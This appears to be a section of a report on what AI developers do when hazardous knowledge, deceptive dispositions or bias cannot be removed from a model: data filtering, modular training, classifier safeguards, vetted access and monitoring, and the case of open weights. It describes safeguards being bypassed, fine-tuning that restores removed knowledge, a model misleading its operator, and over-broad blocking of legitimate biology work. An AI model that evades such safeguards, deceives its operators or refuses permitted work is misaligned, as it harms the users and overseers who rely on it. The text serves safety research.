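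How much harm a failed safeguard causes depends on what an attacker could get elsewhere. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to the news site DIGIT, Anthropic replied that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, removing this ability from Fable 5 would have given very little protection. But any developer can use this excuse, and it fails for the first model to offer a new ability. In biology, Anthropic itself judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

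The developer of a hiring network has to worry that later training on old records could accidentally bring back demographic bias. There is usually no attacker, since few people would want to make the network unfair again.

### How much restoring the property has to cost

If removal and suppression differ only in how hard they are to undo, a developer might reasonably accept an imperfect edit that is hard enough to undo. But the safeguards measured so far take little compute to undo. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning on hazardous biology as models with other safeguards, but that much fine-tuning takes only about 0.05% of the compute used in the original training. Needing that much compute is unlikely to stop anyone able to fine-tune the model at all. Finding the right text and knowing what to do with the result are probably greater obstacles.

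For an open-weight model, undoing the edit also has to be difficult or expensive enough to deter the most capable person who might want to do it. That person can publish the restored weights, and anyone else can then download a model with the property. The developer therefore needs to estimate what that person could do, rather than what an average criminal could. This kind of deterrence works better for a model on a company's servers, where each attacker has to get past the safeguards separately and the company can close the gap after the first success.

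### Partial removal as an extra layer

A developer can also combine partial removal with other safeguards. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in partial removal at Anthropic. The researchers used a small classifier to identify text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with that text and one without it. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance. They found no significant loss on the other tests, which included harmless chemistry and biology questions, although stricter filtering did lower performance in those subjects.

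Filtering the data left two thirds of the measured knowledge in place, so it reduced the knowledge without removing it. The unfiltered model also had little of this knowledge, and the team didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost third. The team presents the work as an experiment and doesn't say that Anthropic filters the data for the models it sells.

Such a layer is useful to the extent that it stops attacks the other layers miss. Suppose a company's output checks miss 2 out of every 100 dangerous requests. If the filter has removed the knowledge needed for half of the requests that get through, only one succeeds. But if the people who evade the checks also paste the missing documents into the prompt, the filter adds nothing. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made up for filtering's weakness against text supplied in the prompt, but not when the attacker also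 fine-tuned the model.

Sceptics argue that filtering is redundant when a model can search the web, because the model can look up whatever the filter removed and the developer needs good output checks anyway. This is a fair objection for a company that runs its own model with search attached, but it is much weaker if somebody steals the weights or if the information is hard to find online. Filtering also takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the compute of training, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

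### Matching the mitigation to the diagnosis

If an attempt to separate the property fails, developers can retrain the model, restrict its use or withhold it. The right choice depends on why the attempt failed. Retraining wastes money if the task itself requires the property, and there is no need to withhold the model if a better edit would work.

| Diagnosis | Mitigation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
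| A weak method hid the knowledge | Try a better method and repeat the tests | Weeks of work on edits that may also fail |
| Knowledge is inseparable in this network | Filter the data or train modularly next time, and restrict the present network until then | Another training run |
| Knowledge is inseparable from the task | Control who has access, and check outputs | Blocked legitimate requests, vetting, monitoring |
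| No edit reliably removes a disposition | Train good behaviour broadly, watch for failures and limit what the system may do | Oversight for as long as the system runs |
| Group membership influences a decision | Constrain the decision and test it | Large tests, and possibly accuracy or equal selection rates |

Finding a better method takes far fewer resources than the other options, and the gain can be large, as Xiao and colleagues' results on hazardous biology showed. While looking for one, the developer should treat the network as though it still has the property.

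### Planning for the next training run

Filtering adds little to the cost of a training run if the developer decides on it beforehand. A developer who discovers the problem afterwards has to pay for the whole run again, so it makes sense to decide about filtering early, when there is the least evidence that removal will fail.

A filter can also fail in ways that are hard to predict without training a model on its output. Chen and colleagues first compared their classifiers on documents written by a language model for this test. The best classifier, a large model with written instructions, scored 0.96 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, and a small classifier scored 0.94. Running the large model on all the training text would have taken too much computation, so they used it only to check what the small classifier had flagged. This combined filter failed, since models trained on its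 output did slightly better on the hazard questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The small classifier alone gave the best results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A developer should therefore try a filter on small models before relying on it for a large one.

Filtering gives every user the same reduced model. If some users have a good reason to want the knowledge, the developer can train a second copy on the removed text, but then has to serve two models. With GRAM, the developer can serve one model and switch its modules on and off separately. Four modules give 16 combinations, so the developer could switch virology on for a hospital and switch every module off for the public. In Roland and colleagues' tests, performance on virology stayed the same when the other modules were also on. The modules added at most 10% to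 the active parameters in the layers that contain them.

GRAM would control access more strongly than a classifier in front of a complete model, because a prompt can't reach a module that isn't running. It would also suit open releases, since the developer could delete the hazardous modules before publishing. But Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they warn that developers may not want to do the engineering work. GRAM also wouldn't help with knowledge that the general part of the network can derive without those modules.

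### One model behind two sets of safeguards

If keeping a model's other abilities also keeps the hazardous knowledge, the developer can still control who uses the model and what it outputs. Anthropic has done this since June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products released that November are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is less restricted.

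The safeguards are mostly classifiers, small AI systems that check requests and answers. When one flags a request to Fable, a less capable model answers instead. That model is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Fable's weights still contain the knowledge in both areas. A company that wants to sell the full model to biologists has a reason to keep that knowledge even if it could remove it, so Anthropic's choice doesn't show that it tried to remove the knowledge and failed.

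The safeguards also block legitimate requests, and averages hide how heavily this affects some users, just as they hid the harm from edits. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported at the first launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Yet Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, so biologists could barely use the model even though programmers would hardly have noticed the safeguards.

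Anthropic defended the broad block by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argued that legitimate and dangerous research are hard to separate, because scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine from it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results then went through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked, so most of the loss was still in the adjacent set.

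Pogorelec reports that by November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. These figures count blocks of every kind, and a classifier that let more dangerous requests through would also block less. The drop is therefore an improvement only if tests on harmful requests show that Fable 5.2 still blocks them as reliably. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

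The remaining loss in performance on general science may be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a test of scientific work by AI agents, and attributes such gaps to the safeguards. Measuring the loss for a virologist would require a test made up of virology tasks.

Output checks can fail, as the Amazon researchers showed. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government then imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, and Fable returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The suspension disrupted everyone who depended on the models, but it was possible only because Anthropic still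 held the weights, since nobody can suspend a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Vetting people instead of requests

OpenAI has put more weight on vetting people for GPT-Rosalind, its series of models for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and describes trusted access as the "primary safeguard". OpenAI reviews each organisation's purpose, governance and security before granting access, watches for misuse afterwards, and can revoke access. No automated system blocks answers as the model writes them, but the model still refuses requests that would clearly help someone make a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply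 for access since September 2026.

The test results in the system card help explain why OpenAI controls access to the whole model. OpenAI trained the model on data about beneficial life sciences, not specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats. Its score on fixing faulty laboratory procedures was 53.3%, up from 44.1% for the general model it was built from. Its score on questions about the stages of making a biological threat rose from 78.3% to 81.1%, and its score on virology troubleshooting fell from 53.7% to 51.2%, though these two changes are small and may be noise. OpenAI counts the laboratory test among its measures of risk. But drug companies also need to fix failed experiments, so it is hard to see how any edit could remove that ability only for attackers.

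Vetting can exclude a good scientist whose small institute lacks the security arrangements that OpenAI requires, and it can admit someone dangerous who works for an approved organisation. It also takes time to set up. Fable was still blocking professional biology and drug development when Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in an access programme for biologists. Monitoring reduces privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days by default, though it is developing monitoring that runs on data in the customer's own systems.

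### When the weights are public

None of these controls work once a model's weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers, train away its refusals, and ignore any conditions on who may use it. The developer has to limit the dangerous capability before release by filtering the training data, deleting modules, or publishing a model that is too weak in the dangerous subject to pose a significant risk.

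Filtering looks like the best of these mitigations for knowledge that training documents teach directly, and Rathi and Radford's evidence that it works better at larger scale is encouraging. Surprisingly little is known about whether developers of open models use it. O'Brien said in 2025 that he had seen few publications or announcements from them about it.

If the property is inseparable from the task, filtering won't work, and the developer has to choose between publishing a less capable model and not publishing. Withholding the weights gives up the benefits of open models, which O'Brien and colleagues say include transparency, open research and decentralised access. Much of the work on separability also depends on open models, because outsiders can't retrain a model without its weights. A developer could also serve a model through an interface for a year, see what people do with it, and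 publish the weights once other models offer the same abilities. This only postpones the risk, but it leaves time to prepare defences.

### Dispositions and biased decisions

A developer who can't remove a tendency to deceive can make it rarer and limit the damage when it appears. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on the reasons for good behaviour carried over to new situations much better than training on examples of the test itself, so it is the more promising approach. Chen and colleagues suggest also filtering out of the training data papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, though they haven't tried it. This might keep a model from learning some of these methods, but ordinary stories about lying would remain in the data.

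Since no training result rules out a failure, the developer also has to look for failures in use. Probes, reviews of the model's written reasoning and checks on its actions miss different failures, so it is better to use several. It also helps to limit what the system may do without approval. If a person has to confirm every payment, a model that misleads its operator about one invoice does less harm than one with full access to the account. Someone has to pay for this supervision for as long as the system runs. Someone also has to repeat the tests after every round of fine-tuning, because a customer who fine-tunes the model can change a disposition without meaning to.

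For bias, the decision is usually easier to control than the network. An employer could use the network only to extract stated facts from each application, such as years of experience, and then score those facts with a fixed rule. A reviewer can read the rule and check whether anything in it acts as a proxy for gender. The employer can test whether gender still affects the extraction by changing the name on each application.

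Such tests have to be large. If a new name changes the decision in 4% of cases, the employer needs about 6,400 pairs of applications to measure the gap between men and women to within half a percentage point. Computers can generate these cheaply for testing a language model, but paying people to prepare them would be expensive. Where the true base rates differ, the employer also has to decide which kind of equality to give up, and can't use a technical method to make that choice.

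### The cost of a wrong verdict

A developer can mistakenly declare a property removed when the edit has only hidden it, or declare it inseparable when a better method or a new training run would have worked. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose that publishing a network with hidden hazardous knowledge would cause harm worth 1,000 units on average. If the developer serves the same network through an interface without special controls, the harm is 50 units, because the developer can notice misuse and withdraw the model. Restricting access costs 10 units whether or not the knowledge is there, and prevents the harm. Before testing, the developer thinks it equally likely that the edit removed the knowledge or hid it. A relearning test detects hidden knowledge 90% of the time, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the knowledge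 is still there, publishing is better than restricting only when

p × 1,000 < 10

so p has to be below 1%. For the interface, p only has to be below 20%.

| Independent tests passed | Probability that the knowledge remains | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of serving without controls | Cost of restricting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 25 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95 | 4.8 | 10 |
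| 2 | 1.1% | 11 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.1 | 10 |

Passing one test is enough to serve this network without special controls, but publishing it requires passing three independent tests. Running the same retraining with three random seeds is closer to one test than to three, because a method that misses the knowledge once will probably miss it again. The estimate of harm could also be off by a factor of ten or more. If the harm were 10,000 units, p would have to be below 0.1%, and three tests would not quite be enough.

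The calculation leaves out the chance to correct a mistake. Anthropic's broad block on biology was a serious error in many individual cases, but the company could narrow it two months later, whereas a developer who publishes first can't undo that decision. This is a reason to start with restrictions when the evidence is uncertain, provided that someone keeps testing whether they are still necessary. Unnecessary restrictions are easy to leave in place because nobody sees the research they prevented.

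For bias, by contrast, the cautious choice can be to keep looking for a way to separate the property. If a bank wrongly concludes that unequal treatment is inseparable from predicting repayment, it may keep a system that turns down people who would have repaid. The mistake harms those applicants, and the bank has little reason to look for it. The bank should therefore require much stronger evidence to conclude that the two are inseparable than to try another method.
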